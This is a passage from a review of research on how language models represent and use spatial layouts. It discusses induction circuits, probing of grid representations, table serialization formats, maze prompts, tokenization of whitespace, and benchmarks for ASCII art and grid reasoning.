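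In another experiment, the researchers "moved" the current word to a different square by changing only the first two principal components of its activation. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new square in 57 per cent of cases, rising to 68 per cent when they changed three components. The figure was 17 per cent without an edit and 16 per cent with a random edit. They describe the result as showing some causal effect but not providing a full explanation.

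*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler account. An induction circuit combines previous-token heads, which copy information about each token to the token after it, with induction heads, which use that information to find what followed the current token earlier. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a random walk, any word that followed "apple" is a neighbour of "apple", so this rule always gives a valid answer without a map.

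Disabling the top 32 induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the probability that the model gave to valid next words from about 0.90 to 0.40, and disabling the top 32 previous-token heads lowered it to 0.30. Disabling 32 other heads at random left it at about 0.85. Disabling the previous-token heads also removed the grid pattern, but disabling the induction heads did not, so the pattern can be present even when the model performs poorly.

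The previous-token heads also suggest where the pattern comes from. They mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid. The post imitates this by giving each of the 16 words a random vector e and adding the average of its neighbours' vectors:

```
mixed vector for word i = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i
```

A plot of the first two principal components has no visible structure before averaging over neighbours, but shows a clear 4 by 4 grid afterwards. This happens because averaging preserves patterns that change slowly across the grid and cancels those that alternate from square to square. Apart from a constant, the slowest patterns vary from side to side and from top to bottom, and these become the main components.

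The post acknowledges gaps in this account. Real attention heads transform the vectors they copy. Previous-token heads are also active from the start of the prompt, whereas the grid appears only after many words. The edits by Park and colleagues do not distinguish between the explanations, because making one word's vector resemble another's could also redirect the copying.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models infer some of a graph's structure while induction circuits operate in parallel. When a prompt mixed walks from two competing graphs in intermediate proportions, the activations encoded both graphs in orthogonal subspaces. Patching late-layer activations from one prompt into another almost completely transferred the preference for one graph. Adding a direction that distinguished the graphs shifted the predictions as intended, while control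 directions of the same length or from shuffled labels did not. These results make pure copying less plausible, but the task still consists of predicting the next step of a walk.

### Whether models can use the inferred grid

A model that has a map should be able to use it for questions other than where the walk goes next. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (February 2026). They call a representation "inert" if researchers can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response. The open models they tested were three sizes of Gemma 3, which Google trained on images as well as text, and the text-only OLMo-2-13B.

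All the models developed a representation of the grid or line behind the walk, and they usually predicted a valid next word when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply. They struggled when the same walk was in the user's message, although their representations were equally good there. The copying explanation fits this failure well. An induction circuit matches the current token to its earlier occurrences, and a few formatting tokens separate the walk from the reply, so the current token is a formatting token instead of the last word of the walk.

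The researchers then added a few examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two squares below it, and asked the models to apply the rule to a new word. The best accuracy on a 4 by 4 grid was about 40 per cent. For a rule that moves only one square, choosing at random among the neighbours seen in the walk would be correct 33 per cent of the time. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates instead, some of the models exceeded 75 per cent. They could therefore learn the rule but lacked a usable map. The grid was also harder to detect in the activations of the same words once they appeared in the examples.

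GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5 could reason in writing before answering. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. With stated coordinates, both Gemini models answered almost perfectly. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often but not always recognized a grid of the right size. All four models are more than a year old, and much stronger ones have replaced them. For the models tested, however, a grid visible in a plot of activations was a poor predictor of whether the model could use it.

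### Coordinates, prose and character grids compared

Martorell presented the same layouts as coordinates, prose and character grids, which allows a direct comparison of how well models use each. A model had to guide an agent to a goal on a 5 by 5 grid, one move at a time. Two formats gave coordinates, two described rows or columns in prose, and two drew the grid with symbols or words in their places. Martorell tested six Llama 3 models, two of which (11B and 90B) can also process images.

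The models succeeded most often when given coordinates. The 8B model reached the goal in 66 per cent of trials with JSON coordinates and in 30 per cent with a grid of symbols. The two largest models reached it in more than 74 per cent of trials with every format.

Martorell probed the text-only Llama-3.1-8B for the squares occupied by the agent and the goal. The probe's input was the average of the activations over all tokens in the prompt. This average also preserves how often each token occurs, so a baseline of word counts is especially relevant. On held-out data, the probes beat a shuffled-label baseline at every layer and in every format. They worked best around layer 5 for coordinates and prose, and around layer 10 for drawn grids. The later peak would be expected if the model has to compute a position from the drawing, since a drawing contains largely the same symbols wherever the agent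 stands, while coordinates use different digits for different squares.

The probes did not transfer well between formats. A probe trained on JSON did poorly on a drawn grid, and probes did significantly better than shuffled labels only when tested in the format they were trained on. Two formats of the same type resembled each other more than formats of different types, but there was little sign of a common map shared by all the formats.

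Some individual dimensions of the activations correlated with position in all six formats: 448 with the agent's horizontal coordinate, 258 with its vertical coordinate and 373 with whether it stood at the edge. None correlated with a particular square. Another 286 correlated with whether the chosen move brought the agent closer to the goal, compared with 12 after shuffling. These 286 were also somewhat more active on unrelated questions about space than on other questions.

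Martorell then set groups of these shared dimensions to zero while the model navigated with JSON coordinates. The success rate was 59 per cent with the model intact, 55 per cent without the 286 dimensions and 62 per cent without those for position. The model evidently does not need them for this task, although it may have other copies of their information. Removing every dimension that correlated with good moves in JSON would have been a stronger test, but these made up 59.7 per cent of the total, and without them the model stopped producing coherent moves. Martorell ran these tests only with JSON, so they do not show whether the model needs the shared dimensions to navigate a drawn grid.

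### How attention finds a table cell

*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) traced attention in 16 models as they answered 2,000 questions about tables from four collections. The tables were in Markdown, which marks cells with vertical bars and line breaks, so alignment did not matter. The paper gives the most detail on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are both text-only.

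To measure how concentrated attention is within a table, the researchers used its entropy:

```
H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ
```

where pⱼ is the share of the table's attention that goes to token j. If attention is even over 100 tokens, H is about 4.6, and if it all falls on one token, H is 0. In the early layers, the models spread attention over the whole table. In the middle layers, entropy reached its minimum as attention settled on a few cells. For the question of which nation won the most gold medals, layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B concentrated on the cell "China" and the heading "Gold". Attention spread out again in the late layers, but the vectors that the model fetched from the table became larger and so contributed more to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sequence of scanning, locating and amplifying.

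They tested the sequence on five models by blocking attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking the first or second quarter lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 percentage points. In models from the Llama family, blocking the last quarter had little effect. Accuracy in one of them, TAMA, fell by 58.8 points with the first quarter blocked, 56.3 with the second and only 6.5 with the last. Models from the Qwen family lost about the same amount whichever quarter was blocked, so the layers' roles differ between model families.

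The evidence for late amplification is weaker than the evidence for early reading and middle-layer retrieval. In the Llama models, the table's measured contribution peaked near the end of the network, where blocking access to the table had the least effect. Vectors in the residual stream also tend to grow with depth, which may account for some of the increase.

For 200 simple lookups, the researchers checked whether the model's answer was among the 20 cells that received the most attention in layers 10 to 15. It was in 53.0 per cent of cases for Llama and 43.9 per cent for Qwen. Twenty cells is a generous cutoff for a small table such as the medal table, which has only 42 cells below its headings. When these layers attended to the correct cell, the final answer was right in 65.6 per cent of cases for Llama and 71.2 per cent for Qwen, so finding the cell helps but does not guarantee a correct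 answer.

These findings don't explain how a model determines which cells share a column. The heads that mattered most for tables largely overlapped with "retrieval heads", which other researchers had found to copy relevant information from any kind of context. Such heads could locate "China" by matching content once the cell's token carries information about its row and heading. That information could come from the row and column numbers that Bassi and Tomar's probes recovered, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether attention depends on those numbers.

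### Features for drawings made of text

In October 2025, Anthropic published a note on its Transformer Circuits Thread about drawings made of text. The researchers had Claude generate smiley faces as ASCII art and as SVG code, removed comments that identified the picture or its parts, and examined which features were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature was active on the eyes in both kinds of drawing and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, they report similar features for mouths and ears, and for whole dogs and cats.

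The eye feature thus responds to spatial information given as spacing in ASCII art, coordinates in SVG and relations in prose. However, it represents what a part of the drawing depicts, not its row or column. The model could recognize an eye from a familiar sequence of characters, since the internet contains many text smileys. A circle or a letter "o" does not activate the features without the surrounding drawing, but the other characters on the same line may provide enough context. Shifting the lines of an ASCII face sideways while leaving their characters unchanged would help show whether vertical alignment matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku also accepts images, and its training on them may have contributed to these shared features.

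The researchers also steered some of the features while the model was drawing, which turned frowns into smiles in ASCII art and added wrinkles to SVG faces. This is better evidence that a model uses its internal representations than the steering experiment with "above" and "below", because the output was a changed drawing rather than the name of a relation. It shows that the model uses a representation of what it is drawing to choose characters, but the model could do this without a general map of rows and columns.

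## Experiments that change the format and keep the content

A researcher can give a model the same table as Markdown or as a list of columns, and the same maze as a drawing or as a list of connections. If the facts and the question are the same in both versions, any difference in accuracy comes from the format. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of table reasoning, uses seven formats and also rearranges tables, for example by swapping columns or turning rows into columns. Ideally, a model's score would stay the same across all these versions.

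The comparison is most informative when it is paired, so that every item appears in both formats. For n items,

```
difference = (right only in format A − right only in format B) / n
```

Items that the model gets right in both formats, or wrong in both, do not affect the difference in accuracy between the formats. Researchers can run this test on commercial models because it does not require access to activations. But two formats rarely differ in only one respect. One may be longer, split into different tokens, occur more often in training data, or state outright what the model must work out from the other.

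### Tables written by row or by column

Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, compared two ways of writing a table. Row-major text goes through the table row by row, and column-major text goes through it column by column. Here is a small table in both forms:

```
Row-major                     Column-major
Columns: Item Colour Price    Item: lamp desk sofa
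lamp green 40                 Colour: green white brown
desk white 95                 Price: 40 95 310
sofa brown 310
```

Suppose the question is what the desk costs. In the row-major version, "desk" and "95" are on the same line, but that line doesn't label 95 as a price. The model has to find that Price is the third heading and take the third value. If it miscounts, it may answer "white", which is in the right row but the wrong column. In the column-major version, the heading Price is on the same line as 95, but the model has to find that the desk is the second item and take the second price. A miscount then gives 40 or 310, which are prices of other items.

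Three values are easy to count. But in a table of 4 rows and 64 columns, a model has to pick the right one of 64 positions in a row when reading in row-major order, and one of 4 positions in a column when reading in column-major order. In a table of 64 rows and 4 columns, these numbers are swapped.

Ma and colleagues compared row-major and column-major text using tables of 256 unique values in five shapes, from 64×4 (rows × columns) to 4×64. Three models, each with roughly 3 billion parameters, answered 300 questions per shape in both formats. The table shows column-major text's lead over row-major text in percentage points.

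| Model | 64×4 | 16×16 | 4×64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −42.3 | −1.3 | +39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −51.7 | −6.0 | +35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −54.0 | +17.7 | +59.0 |

A wide table is therefore not hard in itself. It is hard when the text goes row by row.

Every value was unique, so the researchers could trace each wrong answer to its cell. With row-major text at 4×64, Qwen2.5-Coder chose a value from the correct row 69.0 per cent of the time and from the correct column 4.0 per cent of the time, compared with 25 and 1.6 per cent for random choice. With column-major text at 64×4, it chose from the correct column 77.0 per cent of the time and from the correct row 7.0 per cent of the time. The model thus kept the relation between values on the same line but almost completely lost the one that required matching positions across lines. Ma and colleagues call this relational locality.

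In a second set of tables, in 16 shapes, the researchers tested where to put the headings when a table is written column by column. Average accuracy was 36.4 per cent when each heading stood beside its values and 6.0 per cent when all the headings were listed once at the top, where the model had to count to find both the right column and the right row. The researchers also estimated how table size affected the odds of a correct answer. In row-major text, doubling the number of columns multiplied the odds by 0.41, which would lower an accuracy of 50 per cent to 29, while doubling the number of rows multiplied them by only 0.80. In column-major text with headings beside the values, the factors were 0.71 for columns and 0.41 for rows.

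A test without tables suggests that counting is not the only obstacle. Qwen2.5-Coder received labelled records such as "Red=apple" and had to find the one value that two groups shared. Every record carried its group's name, so the model did not have to match positions. Accuracy was still higher when each group's records were kept together than when they were interleaved. With 8 values per group, it was 36 per cent for grouped records and 24 per cent for interleaved ones. With 16 values, it was 33 and 11 per cent. Both arrangements contained the same tokens, so neither length nor tokenization explains the drop.

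Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they identified no mechanism and used only artificial data. Their models are also far weaker than current commercial ones, so little can be inferred about the best models from the size of these effects.

### Larger models and common table formats

Some evidence from larger models fits the same account. JSON, a common data format, usually repeats the column's name beside every value, so it keeps both relations close together. *MMTU* (2025), a large collection of table tasks, found that GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V3 did better with JSON, mainly because they could more easily match values to columns. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that JSON improved lookups but lowered performance on ordered computations across several rows, and attributed the drop to the extra text.

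*MMTU* also shuffled the rows or columns of its tables, which should not matter for these tasks. Shuffling columns lowered performance more than shuffling rows. When a table is written out row by row, shuffling rows leaves each line intact, while shuffling columns reorders the values within every line. But real tables also tend to have names or dates in the first column, so the larger drop may instead come from the unfamiliar column order.

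The choice among common row-by-row formats matters much less. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, gave 1,089 artificial tables to five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy was 80.8 per cent with CSV, 81.0 with Markdown, 81.2 with HTML and 77.7 with LaTeX, a typesetting language. The scoring software could not interpret 2.7 per cent of the replies to LaTeX tables, so much of the gap between LaTeX and the other formats may be unrelated to finding cells.

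These similar results don't contradict Ma and colleagues, because all these formats keep a row's values together and most of the tables were small, averaging 4 to 16 rows depending on their complexity. Kim and colleagues also kept only questions that two smaller models had answered correctly, which removed many of the harder ones. On real tables with several levels of headings, accuracy fell below 30 per cent and the ranking of the formats changed.

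*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) reports that agents searching a large collection of documents gave more correct answers with HTML tables than with Markdown in 7 of 11 cases. The differences were generally modest, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown. The paper suggests that such preferences reflect what each model saw in training.

### Finding a cell by its row and column number

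A researcher can also leave the table unchanged and vary how the question identifies a cell. *NEEDLEINATABLE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asks for cells by position ("the 3rd row and 4th column") and by content ("the result on 20 August 1960"). A model can answer the second kind of question by matching words, but for the first it has to locate the row and column. The benchmark uses 750 tables, and the figures are average accuracies in per cent.

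| Model | By row and column number | By content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 68.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 35.4 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.9 | 81.0 |

Every model did better by content. The gap was smallest for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer and so can count the rows and columns as they go. All five models are old, so the scores do not indicate what current systems can do.

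The averages probably overstate the difficulty somewhat because they include tables with merged cells, where "the 4th column" can be ambiguous. On these tables, DeepSeek-R1 found 72.4 per cent of cells by number in Markdown but only 9.6 per cent in HTML, although it did slightly better with HTML than with Markdown on simple tables. A different convention for counting merged cells would explain this gap better than an inability to read HTML.

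Simple tables cut to fixed sizes avoid this problem, and accuracy on them fell as the tables grew. GPT-4o found 50.2 per cent of cells by number in 8×8 tables and 17.3 per cent in 32×32 tables. DeepSeek-R1 found 73.3 and 51.2 per cent. Models did best in the first and last rows and worst in the middle, as one would expect if they located rows partly by how close they were to an edge.

The benchmark also includes a version of the tall-and-wide comparison, in which Wang and colleagues turned the rows of ordinary tables into columns, giving tables with about 6 rows and 26 columns. In Markdown, accuracy by number fell from 63.8 to 36.4 per cent for QwQ-32B and from 16.2 to 7.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 lost 2 points or less. Wide row-major tables were thus harder for some larger models too, but made little difference to the strongest model in the test.

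Wang and colleagues also examined attention in some of the models. Attention from a cell often went to earlier cells in the same column, spaced one row apart, and to nearby cells in the same row. This pattern resembles fixed-distance lookup, which rotary position encoding makes simple. It could help a model find where a row and a column cross without needing the row or column number. However, the researchers did not block this attention to test whether the answers depended on it.

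### Mazes as connection lists and as character grids

For mazes, the choice of format can also decide how much of the work the prompt has already done. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four commercial models 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9. Each maze came as a list of connections, like those used to train the maze transformers, and as a grid of characters:

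```
(0,0) <--> (0,1)  (0,1) <--> (1,1)  …

Row 0: ['.', 'S', '.', '#']
Row 1: ['#', '.', '.', '.']
```

The models had to give the shortest path as a series of coordinates. One prompt stated only the task, and another told the model to reason step by step first. The table gives the percentage of 5×5 mazes the models solved without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | List, plain prompt | Grid, plain prompt | List, step by step | Grid, step by step |
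|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8 | 34 | 86 | 34 |
| GPT-5-mini | 32 | 32 | 30 | 32 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14 | 16 | 74 | 30 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods specific to each format and do not develop robust spatial world models. Their main example is Gemini's gap between formats, 86 against 34 per cent. But the results in the table are less uniform than this conclusion suggests. GPT-5-mini did about equally well with both formats, and Gemini did much better on the grid with the plain prompt. When that prompt included three solved mazes, Gemini scored 32 per cent with either format.

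Step-by-step reasoning raised three models' scores on lists by 60 to 78 points, plausibly because a list states which squares are connected. To extend a path from (0,1), the model only has to find the other entries that contain (0,1), which is the kind of matching that induction circuits do well. By writing down each step, it can search the whole maze this way without a map. In a grid, the model has to find the square below by locating the same position in the next line. The row labels help, but it still has to count within the row, so adjacency is harder to derive from a grid than to read from a list.

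The grid may also have made the problem larger, because every wall in the example takes up its own character. A maze of 5×5 squares with walls between them can need a drawing of 11×11 characters, and the model would then have to convert positions in the drawing back into maze coordinates.

The scoring is also a problem. The mazes contained loops and often had several valid routes, but an answer counted only if it matched the stored path exactly. This can hide a model's ability to read a maze. GPT-5-mini produced the expected path in only about 30 per cent of 5×5 mazes written as lists, but it could evidently read the connections, because it answered every question correctly in another of the study's tasks, which asked it to compare path lengths in such mazes.

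Alternative routes cannot explain all of Gemini's gap, since it matched the stored path in 86 per cent of the same mazes when given the list. But with step-by-step reasoning, all four models scored between 26 and 34 per cent on 5×5 grids and between 8 and 16 per cent on 7×7 grids, although their scores on lists differed widely. Something in the grid task, such as the conversion of coordinates, probably lowered all their scores. Claude's zeros with the plain prompt are also doubtful, because with that prompt it scored 28 per cent on 6×6 lists and zero on smaller and larger ones.

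*MazeEval* (2025) tested seven language models on a different maze task. OpenAI's o3 solved every maze up to 15×15, in both English and Icelandic, while the other six models did worse as the mazes grew.

### Spaces, newlines and how tokenizers store them

In the formats so far, commas, bars or labels separate the entries. Li, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Understand Layout*, tested an earlier generation of models on text in which only spaces and newlines showed what belonged together. Their dataset, TextLayoutQA, places shopping lists at different positions on a page:

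```
A            B
apples       chairs
pears
                  C
                  lamps
```

For comparison, the researchers replaced every run of spaces and newlines with a single space, which turns this example into "A B apples chairs pears C lamps". They then asked what a given list contained, or what was on the list in a particular corner.

All seven models scored higher with the layout intact than with it stripped out. The gain ranged from 8 points for Llama2-13B (53.5 to 61.9 on an F-score out of 100) to 33 points for GPT-4-Turbo (65.4 to 98.8). This shows that the models used the spacing, but the two versions differed in content as well as format. The stripped version doesn't indicate that the pears are on list A or which list is in the bottom-right corner, so even a perfect reader could only guess.

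In a second experiment, the researchers kept the content and the newlines but filled the gaps with tabs, an accent mark or the letter a instead of spaces. GPT-4-Turbo scored 98.8 with tabs, 93.9 with the accent mark and 85.4 with the letter, so it could recover most of the layout even from a filler it had probably never seen used this way. The other six models depended heavily on the usual characters to recover the layout, and scored lower with the letter a than with no layout at all. GPT-3.5-Turbo, for example, scored 87.8 with spaces, 61.8 with the layout stripped and 45.8 with the letter a.

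Tokenizers are one likely reason. The longest run of spaces that fit into one token was 15 characters for Llama 2 and ChatGLM3, 32 for Baichuan2 and 81 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A gap of 30 spaces takes at least two tokens in Llama 2 and ChatGLM3 but can be a single token in the others. A model can learn the width of such a token once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku has learned the lengths of its tokens, and add it to its count. Tokenizers are unlikely to have such long tokens for the letter a, because long runs of it are rare in ordinary text.

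Li and colleagues suspected that models learn layout from code, where long runs of spaces are common. They fine-tuned five models on instructions without long runs of spaces, and fine-tuned other copies on the same instructions plus either code or tables aligned with spaces. Adding code raised the TextLayoutQA score in all five models, but by less than 2 points in three of them. Adding aligned tables lowered the score in all five, which suggests that not all spaced text teaches layout. Wang and colleagues' results offer some independent support for the role of code. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder found 65.4 per cent of cells by number in 8×8 tables, compared with 26.4 per cent for the general model of the same size.

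Whether large or small tokens work better depends on the task. In the letter-search task of *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), models looked for words in a grid of letters separated by spaces, so that each letter had its own token. Without the spaces, the tokenizer merged neighbouring letters, and accuracy fell much more steeply as the grids grew. In another task in the paper, removing the spaces significantly improved performance. Listing every letter with its row and column did not help with the letter search.

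### From a format gap to an internal representation

The models that Ma and colleagues tested were more accurate on some formats than on others, so they clearly do not convert every format into the same complete grid and read their answers from it. Their reconstruction preserves the axis that runs along a line of text but becomes unreliable on the other axis as the number of positions grows.

It is harder to tell where in the model the reconstruction fails. A model may score low on a character grid because it never works out the positions, or because it works them out but does not use them. Martorell's navigation study suggests that the second explanation is possible. When the 5×5 grid had words in its cells, Llama-3.1-8B reached the goal in less than 20 per cent of trials, compared with around 10 per cent for the weakest models, which did about as well as random moves. Probes could still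 recover some information about positions in this format, as in all the others. Li, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their maze results, noting that models may encode the spatial structure without using it consistently.

A model may also score poorly in a rare format only because it has had little practice with it. *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (2026) added a component for table structure to Qwen3-4B and trained the component on tables in one format. Scores fell when the tables came in another format, and largely recovered when the researchers trained the component on that format instead. The remaining differences between Markdown and CSV were relatively small.

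Drawn grids can also be the easier format. *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations* (2026) used puzzles that describe a chain of relations between objects and ask how two of them are related. Grids built from the descriptions gave better overall results than prose, lists of relations or coordinates, especially for long chains. A chain of ten relations requires many steps of inference in prose, but once the objects are in a grid, the answer depends only on the positions of the two objects. The best format therefore depends on which relation is needed to answer the question.

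Equal accuracy across formats doesn't show that a model uses a common internal grid either, because it may have a separate, reliable method for each format. A direct test would be to patch the activations that encode a position in a coordinate prompt into the same model while it reads a drawn grid, and check whether its next move changes to fit the patched position. None of these format studies ran this test.

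## Benchmarks of reading grids and character pictures

Success at recognizing character pictures is weak evidence of skill at exact work on grid cells, and vice versa, because recognizing a whole shape tolerates errors about individual positions. A reader can recognize a cat drawn in characters without knowing which character is in row 9, column 14, but needs exact positions to find the mirror image of a square.

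### Recognizing what a drawing shows

*ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested recognition with 3,526 drawings by human artists, mostly from online galleries. The drawings average 17 lines and 636 characters, and they cover 359 concepts, from animals to astrological symbols. Annotators removed any words from them. For each drawing, a model chose among four names from the same group, so the wrong answers for a cat were other animals. Random choice would get 25 per cent right. Three people who each answered 100 questions got between 97 and 100 per cent right.

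The latest version of the benchmark covers more than 50 models, up to GPT-5. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over concepts, for models given the drawing as text, as an image, or as both.

| Model | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.7 | 83.1 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.9 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.2 | – | – |
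| Claude Opus 4 | 31.3 | 40.4 | 36.7 |
| CogVLM2 | 24.7 | 67.8 | 66.7 |

These scores look better than they are because a quarter of all guesses succeed. If a model recognizes a share p of the drawings and guesses at random on the rest, then

```
accuracy = p + (1 − p)/4
```

By this estimate, GPT-5 recognized about 41 per cent of the drawings from text and 84 per cent from images. DeepSeek-V3, the best text-only model in the test, recognized about 15 per cent. The true shares may be even lower, because a model can sometimes rule out an option without recognizing the drawing.

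Models given text did better on short drawings than on long ones, while models given images improved with length up to about 800 characters, where their scores levelled off or fell. Jia and colleagues attribute the text result to density. In a small drawing, a few consecutive punctuation marks can be enough to suggest a dog, and a model can link them to dogs much as it links a phrase to a topic. In a large drawing, the distinguishing features span many lines and appear only when the lines are stacked. If so, much of the success on text comes from recognizing fragments and requires little reconstruction of the layout.

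A training experiment fits this explanation. Qwen3-8B scored 28.3 per cent on text, and neither written reasoning (27.2) nor training on drawings paired with answers (26.2) helped. Training on explanations that GPT-5 wrote while seeing both text and image raised the score to 35.7 per cent. These explanations describe a drawing piece by piece. Jia and colleagues think the model learned to identify and combine memorized pieces rather than to perceive two dimensions. They suspect that the underlying obstacle is tokenization, which ignores vertical alignment.

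Models may have memorized whole drawings too. Many drawings have been on public websites for years, often beside a title that a model could have learned along with the characters. Jia and colleagues took 100 drawings that one model, Llava-v1.6-34B, had named correctly in every form, and replaced up to 20 per cent of the visible tokens with spaces. The model still named 84 per cent of them correctly from text. This seems to be only weak evidence against word-for-word recall, because the model's overall score on text was 28.6 per cent, so many of its original 100 correct answers were probably lucky. A model that picks an option for reasons unrelated to the drawing will often pick it again when the drawing changes. Drawings made after a model's training would be a better test.

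A model that learns to recognise drawings in images does not automatically learn to read them from characters. In the same results, CogVLM2 named two thirds of the drawings from images but did no better than chance when it received them as characters. Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 25.1 and 29.8 per cent on text, slightly below their text-only counterparts (27.6 and 31.7). However, closed multimodal models had the three highest text scores. Their training differs from that of the open models in many ways, so the benchmark cannot isolate the effect of training on images.

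Adding the text to the image lowered the scores of all five closed models, by 7 points for GPT-4o, even though the text gives the exact characters and the image gives their arrangement. Jia and colleagues conclude that no model benefited, but their leaderboard shows five open models gaining up to 3 points. Attention to single characters can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers shrank the images until the characters blurred, the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-VL model rose from 34.8 to 52.3 per cent.

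### A second set of drawings, and a failed way to score them

*ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 5,135 drawings in 752 classes from a single gallery, again with four options. Averaged over classes, GPT-4o scored 80.2 per cent on text and 82.2 on images. Its image score is almost the same as on ASCIIEval, but its text score is 37 points higher. The higher text score is more likely due to memorization or words left in the drawings than to easier wrong options, which should have raised both scores. A model can use words more easily as text than as part of a picture. The text scores on the two benchmarks differ so much that a score for "reading ASCII art" means little without the details of the test.

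Other models had more trouble with text. GPT-5-mini scored 62.4 per cent on text, compared with 84.1 on images. The older GPT-4o-mini scored 77.6 on text, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 31.9. A 50-token limit on replies may have hurt GPT-5-mini more, because it normally reasons before it answers. As on ASCIIEval, giving models both text and images brought no real gain.

Luo and colleagues also looked for an automatic way to judge models' drawings. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each draw five pictures per class, then rendered the drawings as images and passed them to CLIP, a model that turns images into vectors so that similar images have similar vectors. Two drawings of the same class should then have more similar vectors than two drawings of different classes. But CLIP ranked a same-class pair above a different-class pair only about 55% of the time (an AUC of about 0.55), where chance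 is 50%. Training CLIP on ASCII art helped only a little.

The AUC rose to 0.83 for classes whose drawings had a high average similarity, but selecting these classes favors a higher AUC because their same-class pairs already score high. In one passage, *ASCIIBench* attributes the weak results to the quality of the drawings, and in another to CLIP. Either way, similarity between CLIP embeddings is a poor measure for drawing benchmarks of whether a model has drawn the right thing.

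### Exact positions in growing grids

*Stuck in the Matrix* used five tasks on square grids of characters, including the letter search that revealed the effect of spaces between letters. The researchers increased the size of the grids and ran each setting ten times. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the five smallest and the five largest grids in each task. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet both without written reasoning and with up to 16,000 tokens of it.

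| Task | Largest grid | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the quadrant that holds an X | 300×300 | 86 → 35 | 98 → 61 | 98 → 58 |
| Reflect the X and give its coordinates | 200×200 | 14 → 0 | 62 → 0 | 70 → 0 |
| Find the letters nearest to and farthest from the X | 200×200 | 76 → 8 | 96 → 40 | 100 → 16 |
| Find a three-letter word | 100×100 | 72.5 → 0 | 95 → 2 | 95 → 0 |
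| Slide the X until it hits a wall or edge | 75×75 | 64 → 16 | 92 → 2 | 88 → 20 |

The fourth one tested, GPT-4o, did worse than these on most tasks. On the largest grids it named the correct quadrant 22 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Most mistakes in the quadrant task came from misreading the grid. The models usually named the quadrant that matched the position they inferred for the X, but that position was often wrong. A quadrant answer can still be correct when the inferred position is off by several columns, unless the X is near a dividing line, whereas any such error makes a reflected coordinate wrong. This would explain why accuracy fell to zero in the second task. An approximate count, like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for line breaks, would produce the same pattern.

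Misreading explains only some of the errors. About half the errors in the distance task were arithmetic mistakes. In the sliding task, the models often passed through walls, and the researchers could not tell whether the models had miscounted the walls' positions or overlooked the walls.

Models did best on hidden words running from left to right, next best on those running from right to left, and worst on those running from bottom to top. Familiarity with ordinary spelling could explain why left-to-right words were easiest, but not why right-to-left words came second, since backward spelling is unusual too. Backward words do keep their letters on one line, though, and the experiments with table formats also found that models preserve relations best within a line.

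When the researchers drew lines through the middle of the grid and removed the spaces, both versions of Claude named the quadrant correctly almost every time, and the OpenAI models did so about 80 per cent of the time. With the lines in place, the models could compare the X with a visible mark instead of counting to find the middle.

Written reasoning did not consistently improve results, perhaps because the token limit was too low. A 200×200 grid has 40,000 cells, so Claude could not have listed them all in 16,000 tokens. The models are also more than a year old, and their failures on large grids are weak evidence about current systems.

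### Positions given as coordinates

Two benchmarks from 2026 state positions as coordinates, so they test what a model can do with a layout once it has one.

Sidhu and Hockenmaier published their benchmark in March, with 100 test questions per task. In the navigation task, a model might have to turn the path (0,0), (2,0), (2,1) into "right 2, forward 1". Gemini 3 Pro answered every question in this task correctly. In a harder version, directions depend on which way the traveller is facing, so "forward" after a right turn means further right on the grid. Qwen2.5-72B gave correct instructions for every path when directions were fixed, but for only 47 per cent in the harder version. GPT-4o fell from 89 to 67 per cent.

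In another task, models had to describe where one object is relative to a second object, as seen by a viewer. Gemini scored 93 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 65.5. Many models described an object between the viewer and the second object as "behind" the second object instead of "in front of" it, as if the second object were the viewer.

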